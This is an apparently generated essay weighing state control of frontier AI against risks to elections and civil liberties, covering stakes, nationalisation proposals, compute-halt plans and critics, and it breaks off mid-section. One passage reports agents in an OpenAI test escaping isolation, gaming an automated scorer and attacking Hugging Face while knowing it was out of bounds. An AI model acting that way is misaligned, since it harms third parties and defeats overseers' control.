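# Government control of AI development: safety benefits and the risks to elections and civil liberties

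## What government control of AI development means

Government control of AI development is a state's power to decide how people build and use artificial intelligence. A government can get that power by owning AI companies, funding their work, signing contracts with them, passing laws, or privately pressuring their executives. The debate centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which may follow it and would match or exceed skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. In 2026, private companies build nearly all frontier models. The best-known companies are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google.

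Some politicians and researchers want the state to take over part of AI development, mainly because a government could impose safety measures that competing firms skip. Others answer that a leader could use the same powers to manipulate an election or monitor opponents. Much depends on which kind of control they mean, because a government can fund an AI model, give orders about it, or do both.

### Making a frontier model

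*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) divides the AI supply chain into four layers: chips and the equipment that makes them, the data centres that run the chips, the data and models, and the applications people use. A developer starts near the bottom, with computing power, and buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips. It also gathers data (web pages, books, computer code, images) and filters out what it does not want.

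The next step is training, in which software repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text. After each round, it adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, based on its errors so that its predictions improve slightly. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it.

After this process, a model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers adjust its behaviour. They give it examples of good answers, have people or other models grade its replies, and train it further to produce replies like those that score well. At this stage, the developer decides which requests the model refuses, how it talks about a disputed election, and whose instructions it follows when two conflict.

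The last step is deployment. The company usually runs the model on its own servers, adds standing instructions that users never see, stores conversations and chooses its customers. If it publishes the model's weights instead, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that the developer can't monitor.

A government that funds or owns AI development can intervene at any stage. It can decide who is able to train a large model by supplying or withholding chips. It can open state archives as training data or order a developer to leave material out. It can demand safety tests before a training run or a release. When the developer adjusts the trained model, the government can press for it to refuse certain requests or favor certain views. Once the model is deployed, the government can decide who gets access and who reads the logs.

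These steps differ greatly in cost. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a leading frontier model costs $2 billion. Changing how a finished model talks about one subject costs a tiny fraction of that, and rewriting its standing instructions costs almost nothing. So a state can pay for the expensive steps and still have no influence over the cheap ones, which most directly affect what voters read and who learns what they typed.

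### From research grants to a single national project

Forms of government control range from weak to strong. They are better distinguished by who decides what the model does and who can read its users' data than by the size of the budget.

| Form | What the state does | Who decides what the model does | Who can read users' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants and public computing | Pays scientists or firms, or lends them chips | The scientists or firms | Whoever runs the finished model |
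| Public option | Funds a model and offers it alongside private ones | The public body or university that builds it | The body that runs the service; nobody else, if users run their own copies |
| Equity stake | Owns shares in an AI company | The company's managers, unless the shares carry votes, board seats or a veto | The company |
| Soft nationalisation | Directs private firms through stakes, contracts, security rules and orders | The company, within limits that officials set | The company, plus any agency that a contract or order lets in |
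| Full nationalisation | Takes over the companies or their assets | Managers who answer to the government | The state |
| Centralised project | Runs the only effort in the country that develops the most advanced AI | The project's political chain of command | The state, and users have no rival service of the same quality |

The last column needs a caveat, because courts and police in most countries can already demand particular records from a private company. The difference further down the table is whether anyone with separate interests and lawyers can challenge a request before the data is handed over.

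Nationalisation differs from a centralised project. A state could own one AI company and let it compete with others, as some states do with airlines, whereas a centralised project ends the competition. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, associates the idea of outright seizure with an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and thinks it unlikely in most democracies. Kalash expects nationalisation to happen more slowly, through subsidies, equity stakes, export controls and firms' dependence on government customers, and holds that by this definition it has already begun. That definition is very broad, since an unconditional subsidy gives officials no more say over a model than a tax cut would. The term "soft nationalisation" fits better where officials have started to give directions that firms feel obliged to follow.

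### Paying for AI without steering it

OpenAI might have been a public project. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the New York Times in 2021 that the company had first asked the public sector for money and found no interest, a remark Tan and colleagues quote.

Swiss taxpayers funded Apertus, a language model that two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained on a public supercomputer and released in September 2025. Academics made the decisions about the model. The institutions published the weights, the training code and a full account of the data. Now that the weights are public, no Swiss minister can read what somebody types into a private copy of Apertus or change how that copy answers. A future government could still pressure the universities over the next version.

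This approach is weak because few people use the models it produces. Tan and colleagues rate national laboratories such as Swiss AI, the programme behind Apertus, well on public value and national independence, but find them uncompetitive with frontier labs, apart from some use in the public sector. Publicly funded models from Sweden, Singapore and Spain have the same problem. The laboratories have powerful supercomputers, but they lack risk capital and product skills, and they worry more than private firms do about copyright suits. A public model might get $30 million, which buys very little at the frontier. Even Mistral, France's leading private AI company, had less than 4% of the French consumer chatbot market in mid-2025. The proposed remedy is a Public AI Company, in which middle-sized countries would pool their efforts as France, Germany, Britain and Spain did with Airbus.

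The kind of public AI that is hardest to abuse also has the least influence over the industry. A state that wants more influence has to spend far more or start directing private firms.

The European Union mainly funds computing. Its AI factories are publicly funded supercomputing centres where researchers and start-ups can train models, and it plans much larger "gigafactories". Providing computing gives the EU little control over the companies that use it. For example, the Finnish company Silo AI had support from European public supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it.

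India began with a similar approach. Through the IndiaAI Mission, the government subsidises computing power and backs start-ups, which Sitaraman and Parek classify as outsourcing to the private sector. Kalash points to reports that the government may also take a small stake in Sarvam AI, one of the country's leading AI companies, in return for public support. The principle would be that the public gets a share of any product that public computing helps to build. A small stake would not let the government edit Sarvam's models. The subsidised chips might give it more influence, because a firm that needs another allocation next year has a reason to please the officials who grant it.

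In China it is much harder to tell whether the government is funding a company or directing it. Sitaraman and Parek describe a "state-corporation fusion" in which the government works through investment funds and state-owned enterprises, helps favoured companies with money and friendly regulation, and keeps significant influence over many leading technology firms. Several of the best Chinese models come from private companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, but an outsider could learn little from a list of shareholders about who can give these companies orders.

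### The United States in late 2026

US president Donald Trump told TIME magazine in late September 2026 that he would not nationalise the leading AI companies, but he said "I might" about taking shares in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Talks about government stakes in AI companies had been under way for months. In June, the news outlet NOTUS reported that officials had discussed having AI firms cede shares voluntarily and that Altman had pitched the idea to Trump in 2025, according to CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. The cabinet had not agreed on what to do with the shares. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard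 Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Under either plan, the shares would mainly provide money for the public. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake, which might go into a dedicated public fund, according to Hindustan Times's *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed one. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for 50% public ownership of the biggest AI companies. By early December, nobody had announced a federal stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

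The idea is less unusual than it would have been two years earlier. The government had acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term without approval from Congress, by a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It cost $8.9 billion and had been worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* in October. Trump has also raised the possibility of investing in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on.

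The US government's stake in Intel is passive and came with no board seats, as Thubron noted in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, but the government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets officials veto some of the company's decisions. The size of a shareholding is therefore a poor guide to how much power it gives. Kalash argues that any stake in an AI company should sit in a separate fund with its votes capped or suspended.

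Meanwhile, the administration has gained considerable influence over AI companies in which it owns no stake. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking leading developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release. The tests are voluntary, and in the order Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences for AI models, according to *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*, by the law firm Alston & Bird. Yet that month OpenAI delayed the wider launch of a model at the administration's request, and officials ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its most advanced models, though they later lifted that order.

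In July two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice the labs had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts appear in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two anonymous sources are thin evidence for a standing system of control, but the delayed launch and the order to Anthropic at least show that officials could get what they wanted in particular cases.

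There have since been more rules, but they are not much clearer. On 29 September several companies signed a White House accord, promising to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the findings. According to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by Baker Botts, another law firm, the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Two weeks later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the administration's approach as a "de facto" licensing system with an unpublished framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

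A government can control AI companies without owning them, as the remarks of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, show. Asked in September whether the government should own part of the AI companies, he answered "I hope not", according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. But as a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, he has also said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* cites that remark as a sign that the voluntary agreements may not be very voluntary. On the ladder above, the United States looks like an early case of soft nationalisation, in which the government mostly puts pressure on deployment (who may use a model, and when).

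### Capture, backsliding and the next government

One risk of government control is what political scientists call capture, in which those who gain control of a public institution use it for private or partisan ends. Economists mostly use the word for an industry that gains influence over its own regulator. This could happen with AI too, since a government that owns part of a company may hesitate to investigate it. Capture can also be political, as when a ruling party uses a tax office to harass its opponents.

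Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by people who hold office legally. After Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in Hungary in 2010, it rewrote the constitution and the election law and enlarged the constitutional court, all by parliamentary vote. Scholars often use the word "illiberal" for leaders like this, who weaken courts, the press, the opposition or minority rights to keep power. Because each step follows procedure, the civil servants who carry it out may never face an obvious moment to refuse.

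The central problem of government control is that powers people create for a government they trust pass to its successors. The Cato Institute warns that "this and any future administration" could use the present American rules to punish an AI company as "too woke" or as a source of misinformation. Those two complaints tend to come from opposite parties, and neither can count on being the one in power. No specific statute limits these sanctions to the riskiest uses of AI, and the executive does not have to publish its reasons.

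How much power a new head of government inherits over AI depends on the form of state control. A grant programme gives them little beyond the ability to stop paying. A stake in a company gives them whatever votes or vetoes came with the shares. A nationalised laboratory would give them the model's weights, the staff who adjust its behaviour and the users' conversations on their first day in office, without a new law. A later government can sell shares and rescind orders, but it cannot be sure of recovering every copy of the weights.

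Keeping the state out of AI development does not remove the danger, since a determined leader could still take control by passing new laws or declaring an emergency. In 2026, American officials did not need to own a model to hold it back. But an earlier government can affect how long a takeover would take and how many officials, judges and engineers would have the chance to refuse.

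## The case for public control

People who want the state in charge of AI development usually argue from safety or from accountability. The safety argument is that competing companies cut corners and only a government can make all of them slow down. The accountability argument is that voters can remove a government but have no say in who runs OpenAI or Google. Many people hold both views, but the two concerns can call for different remedies. A law that slowed every company would not change who owns them, and a public shareholding might do nothing to slow development.

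OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory, Futurism reported. He also wanted a close partnership between governments and AI companies, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The Defense Department had just threatened his rival Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry. His remark may have been a polite response to that threat, so it is weak evidence that he wants a government project.

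### Why companies won't slow down alone

Suppose two companies have finished their models and could each spend another three months testing. If both wait, neither falls behind. If only one waits, the other wins customers, whose money helps pay for its next model. Each company therefore does better by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. Both release, although both would have preferred that both wait.

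Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July Axios (2026) applied the term to the leading AI laboratories. That week, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The signatories included senior executives such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A government could supply the means to slow down without owning the companies.

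A government can change the companies' choice by penalizing early release. If a company would gain *g* by releasing early, and officials catch offenders with probability *p* and impose a penalty of *F*, the company does better to wait when *p* × *F* is greater than *g*. A fine may not deter a company that could gain a lead in an industry worth trillions of dollars, but losing access to chips could. The rule also has to reach every serious competitor, or it will hold back only the companies that obey it.

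Companies could try to make the same agreement among themselves. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and outside evaluation of models. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

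Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paid subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

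The suit may well fail, because executives who publicly endorse an essay have not obviously agreed to anything binding. But Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said there is "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law.

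The plaintiffs accept that Congress could regulate AI and that the companies could ask for an exemption. So even by their account, a law could openly do what they say a private pact cannot. This makes the lawsuit a good argument for legislation but a much weaker one for public ownership.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Racing is only part of the worry. A company may also fail to control a model that it is still testing.

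In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. About 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced much of this to tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. The agents were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their transcripts show that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined it anyway.

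In this incident, one of the best-funded laboratories in the world could not contain its own test. Competition was not necessarily the cause, because a government laboratory that ran the same test with the same weak barriers could have had the same result.

The aftermath also supports public control, because how much the public learned depended on OpenAI's choice to cooperate. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI let them work on its premises for a total of six days and gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their remit did not cover the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

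METR then called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would examine, for example, whether particular training runs had taught the agents to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months and would need deep access, which a company in a hurry might refuse. A state could compel that access, as states already do after plane crashes.

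Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, drew a similar conclusion from the summer's incidents, in which, he said, both OpenAI and Anthropic models had hacked real organisations. His office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) calls for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which again means law.

### How a government could stop a dangerous project

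In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that governments should stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Officials can find a building with 100,000 chips much more easily than they can find every small cluster.

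Deleting a dangerous model afterwards would not solve the problem, because developers make many copies of the weights on many machines during training. Nobody knows how to prove to an outsider that every copy has been deleted.

Barnett's plan has several steps:

1. Governments track new AI chips from the few factories that make them, and look for the chips that companies have already bought.
2. They move all clusters above a certain size into data centres that they can monitor.
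3. They ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing.
4. Monitoring devices, helped by inspectors or cameras, check whether the chips are training a new model or only running an old one.
5. Governments restrict research that would make the ban easy to evade, such as work on training one model across many small sites.
6. Rival states do the same and verify one another's compliance.

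The ban weakens as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, an equally able model trained for the same length of time two years from now would need about 11,000 chips at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast rate. Nobody could design a lasting rule without knowing which rate is closer to the truth. The falling need for chips is also why the plan has to restrict research as well as chips, which is a far more intrusive step for a government.

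The plan would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. That assumption is harder to make after the attack on Hugging Face.

**Protecting the weights.** Theft could defeat the plan, since a thief gets the model without training it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To protect weights, a developer has to keep few copies, limit who can reach them, vet those people, and watch for large transfers of data. A company can do most of this, but it slows research and costs money, so the prisoner's dilemma applies here too. A state can impose the same standard on every developer. It can also run background checks, prosecute thieves, and use counterintelligence to find out who is planning a theft. Barnett warns that surveillance might come too late if somebody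 has already taken a copy, and that a developer's own staff could extract weights more easily than an outsider could.

**Using secret intelligence.** A company considering waiting has to guess how far its foreign rivals have got, and it has good commercial reasons to assume that they are close. A government can learn more from satellite images, financial records and spies. Barnett wants governments to track progress abroad so that they know when a rival is approaching a dangerous capability. Intelligence agencies could also look for secret training runs spread over many small clusters. Smuggled chips would be a blind spot because they often leave no formal records.

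Voters can't check secret intelligence, and officials who want to speed up AI development can cite it as easily as those who want to slow it down.

**Acting in time.** Barnett mainly fears that governments will wait to act until they no longer can. Chips are spreading to more countries, partly through smuggling. Companies are trying to automate AI research, which would make limits on human researchers much less useful. The more people rely on AI, the more a halt would hurt them, and AI companies will have more money to lobby against one. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and so recommends taking cheap steps now, including chip tracking, compulsory reports on what new models can do, protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

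None of those steps requires the state to own an AI company. The paper makes a strong case for a government that can inspect AI laboratories and shut them down, but it barely discusses who should own them.

### Voters, chief executives and the Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders considers ownership of AI companies a central question. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he objects that a handful of billionaires will decide the future of AI "with virtually no democratic input". He also considers it unfair that the companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism and conversations that belong to everyone, mostly without permission or payment. He concludes that the public should get both a share of the wealth and a vote.

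On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to do this, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, the chips and equipment that go into them, or advanced robotics. Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half the company. Where founders hold shares with extra votes, the government would receive an equal number of those as well. A company with other lines of business would have to separate its AI operations within 90 days.

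The shares would go into a fund under a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The President would nominate four commissioners from names supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from names supplied by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

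The commission would vote the shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those votes allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block decisions that needed a majority but could not pass them alone. It would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and publish its votes every quarter.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the lists of candidates for the commission as bipartisan, but the bill does not guarantee this. Majority leaders supply both lists. For five of the seven seats, they must consult the senior members of both parties on a committee, but they need not follow the advice. A party that held the White House and both chambers would therefore choose all seven commissioners, although three of them could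 not be its own members.

The commission's independence would also make it less accountable. Voters could not remove a commissioner whose decisions they disliked, and a newly elected president could do so only with proof of misconduct. This protection makes it harder for a president to abuse the commission, but it weakens Sanders's claim that the public would be in charge.

The bill has a gap as a safety measure. Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", but the bill forbids the commission, which would own half of each competing company, to use its votes in a way that coordinates those companies' conduct. The commission could vote against a dangerous release at OpenAI, and separately against one at Anthropic, but the clause appears to prohibit a joint slowdown across the industry.

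Sanders's bill went to the Senate Finance Committee the day he introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Donald Trump was friendlier to the general idea than his party was, saying that on economics he and Sanders "have things that aren't that far apart". Dolan's *Automatic for the people* quotes this remark and asks how a government shareholder would use its influence.

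### A public competitor instead of a public stake

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share the senator's goals but think his method would backfire. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that a government which owns half of a company comes to share the company's interests. If the fund holds shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, the fund's managers will support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. The government would have a reason to relax rules, tolerate the mistreatment of workers and suppress competition.

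Their main example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund is the largest in the world. They say that its stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on the industry has held back its climate policy. They make the same complaint about American public pension funds, whose duty to earn money overrides any wish to steer companies. They also suspect that AI billionaires are open to public stakes because they expect to get more back in favourable policy than they give up in stock.

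The two men were writing in early June, ten days before the bill came out, and its text addresses part of their criticism. Directors appointed by the commission could put safety or workers ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. But the bill would also let Congress spend 5% of the fund's market value each year, which Sanders's office says could start with a payment of more than $1,000 to every American. If the commission blocked a dangerous model and the fund lost a fifth of its value, the money available for a $1,000 payment would fall to about $800. Commissioners might accept that, but politicians who had to explain the smaller payment to voters would complain to them.

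Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather use separate policies to share AI's wealth and to influence the technology. Taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on data centres' energy use, would share the wealth. A public AI model would influence the technology, because companies would have to match or beat it to win customers. They cite Apertus, the Swiss public model. They admit it does not seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they rate it far above those models for transparency and copyright compliance.

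*How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) set out an earlier, more specific version of the plan. It proposed a federal agency called the Centers for AI Services, named after the body that administers public health insurance. The agency would involve the public in deciding what data to train on, how to adjust the model and whose interests to protect. The paper suggested an agency about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion. Tan and colleagues estimate that one leading training run costs $2 billion, which is more than that budget.

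A small public option would not ease the race much, and a bigger one would add another competitor. Its value for safety may lie in its staff, since a regulator that has never trained a model is easy to mislead. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, argue that officials who build AI systems themselves can judge private ones more accurately. They pair the public option with the kind of regulation governments apply to public utilities.

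Sanders and colleagues also saw the political danger. They wrote that a public agency would operate amid "shifting political winds" and that the country couldn't rebuild such a service every four to eight years. They answered that democratic institutions acting in good faith must run it. This answer relies on hope for good faith more than on the agency's design, so it fails if the government acts in bad faith, which is what worries critics of government control.

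### The call for nationalisation

By August 2026 Schneier and Nathan Sanders had gone further, proposing in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the state nationalize the two firms only if investors turned away from them. They noted that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI had founded both companies, and that market incentives had then co-opted both companies.

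Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that the government should take over these companies now. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not be allowed to keep. Some of its makers say that it could kill everyone, while critics suspect that such warnings are a way to raise share prices. Ackerman observes that the public cannot see inside the laboratories to tell which is true, and he considers either one a reason to take the companies away from their owners.

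He overstates part of his evidence. He says Anthropic thinks a model "should be permitted" to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. He bases this on a bill the company drafted, which would let regulators block a model's release above roughly that level of harm. Setting a threshold for one drastic sanction doesn't permit everything below it. But he fairly objects that a company helped write the threshold at which the government may intervene against it.

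In Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman argued that only the state is powerful enough to match the AI owners. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing, because the issue is sovereignty and "the people must win". His proposed legal tool is the Defense Production Act.

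Confiscation without payment would conflict with the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Using the Defense Production Act also raises a political problem, because the act gives its powers to the president, and a public takeover would therefore begin with one person's order. Sanders's proposal would at least put a commission between the White House and the companies.

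### States can race too

One objection to the safety argument is that a government in charge of AI would have rivals of its own. The Trump administration openly wants American laboratories to outpace Chinese ones. Even Sitaraman and Pascal, who support public AI, recommend it partly as a better way to keep the American lead over China than relying on a few dominant companies. A national laboratory that politicians had founded to keep that lead would have a strong reason to hurry.

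Barnett accepts that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint needs an international agreement with checks that each side trusts. The START treaties are a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. An AI agreement has an advantage for now because two countries dominate the field and could bring their allies with them. But it would be harder to verify, because inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they can count missiles.

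Companies cannot sign treaties or admit foreign inspectors to a whole country's data centres, so this argument favours a strong role for the state, though not state ownership. Barnett expects governments to resist inspections of military data centres and secret research programmes, and warns that each side will need proof that the other has no hidden project. If the United States moved its best AI work into a classified national laboratory, China would find American promises harder to verify, because the laboratory would be harder to inspect than a private company working in a commercial data centre.

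### Which safety measures need ownership

Most of the measures in the safety argument need legal authority and competent officials. Ownership would make some of them quicker.

| Measure | What it requires | What ownership would add |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on new models, audits, resident inspectors | Law | Little |
| Independent investigation of incidents | Law that compels access | Quicker access to staff and records |
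| Chip tracking and limits on training | Law, plus a treaty to bind rivals abroad | Nothing, and it may make foreign inspection harder |
| A slowdown by all domestic companies | A common rule, or an antitrust exemption | An order could replace a new law |
| Security for model weights | Law that sets standards and allows staff vetting | Direct control over staff and copies |
| Use of secret intelligence | Security clearances for some company staff | Wider sharing within the project |
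| An order to halt a training run | Law, with power to cut off chips or electricity | No private owner to resist or sue |
| Merging rival laboratories into one | Ownership, or control close to it | The measure itself |
| Giving up profit to put safety first | Ownership, or a non-profit structure | The measure itself |

The main safety argument for public ownership of AI companies is that full ownership could remove the profit motive for racing. A law can forbid specific dangerous acts, but it can't easily make shareholders want less money, and a company that wants to race will look for loopholes. Half-ownership with an annual dividend would not remove that motive. Whether a single merged project would be safer than several regulated ones is a separate dispute.

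Government ownership can also weaken legal oversight. Kalash warns against a government that is shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once, and wants strict barriers between those roles. Without such barriers, the officials who inspect a laboratory would answer to the same leaders who depend on its success.

Legal limits on AI depend on politicians being willing to pass them. In September 2026 Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Yet he had been open since June to the government taking shares in the leading AI companies. A government with those views could own half of OpenAI and still not want to slow it down.

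## The case for keeping AI development out of government hands

The case against government control starts with the incentives of politicians. A president who owns or directs AI companies can reward the friendly ones, punish the critical ones, and influence what their models tell the public. While several private companies compete, somebody who distrusts one model can use another, which they couldn't do if the government ran the only good one.

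### What political owners might do

In June 2026, while the Trump administration was discussing government stakes in AI companies, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against the idea. He argues that officials who co-own AI companies have to decide which ones deserve support and which uses of AI are acceptable, so companies work to please officials more than customers. He cites reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that state-owned companies suffer from politically motivated interference and can be used to channel patronage and political money.

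Thierer's most concrete example is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened to revoke some licences over coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' comments about Trump. Thierer expects officials with influence over AI companies to use the same tactics on the output of models. But the FCC doesn't own the broadcasters, and Carr's threats relied on vague licensing powers, so the example counts against vague regulation at least as much as against public ownership.

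David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a similar prediction that month. He warned that conservatives should fear a "central government AI" even more than a government digital currency (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). "AI won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality," he wrote. He thought a government could use such a system to rewrite history, watch Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

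Some of that doesn't require ownership, since a government already runs its benefits system and could buy the AI to police it from a private supplier. Sacks also has money at stake. He co-founded Craft Ventures, an investment firm that has backed the AI coding company Replit and the defence contractor Anduril, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

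Greg Lukianoff, who runs the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, worries less about favouritism than about the search for knowledge. He thinks people find the truth slowly, by testing one another's claims, and that this works only if nobody can forbid a question. AI models are becoming part of that process. If one institution decides what every model may say, no rival can expose its mistakes.

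Lukianoff (2024), in *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee*, said that civil libertarians fear "a government monopoly on advanced AI" more than they fear the spread of AI. Thierer quotes the phrase against nationalisation. But Lukianoff then said it was more likely that heavy regulation would leave a few existing companies in charge with the government's approval. He was mainly warning Congress about regulation, which many opponents of public ownership recommend instead.

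The columnist Ezra Klein has proposed that the government build a model to compete with private ones, a much milder step than a monopoly. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues in his reply, *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), that even this would go badly. He says the government would have to outbid the richest companies in history for engineers and chips, and that powerful legislators would fight over where the data centres went. He points to Healthcare.gov, the federal insurance website that failed at its launch despite years of preparation, and predicts that a government model would be obsolete before anyone finished it.

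That prediction is too strong, because the Swiss universities finished Apertus, although it can't compete with the best private models. Nighohossian is more persuasive about the model's output. The designers would have to choose which sources to trust, and he suspects that the weight they gave the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times would depend on who was president.

### Golden shares and U.S. Steel

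Nighohossian adds that a government shouldn't own an AI company, just as it shouldn't own a steel mill. The US government doesn't own U.S. Steel, but since June 2025 it has had a say in how the company is run.

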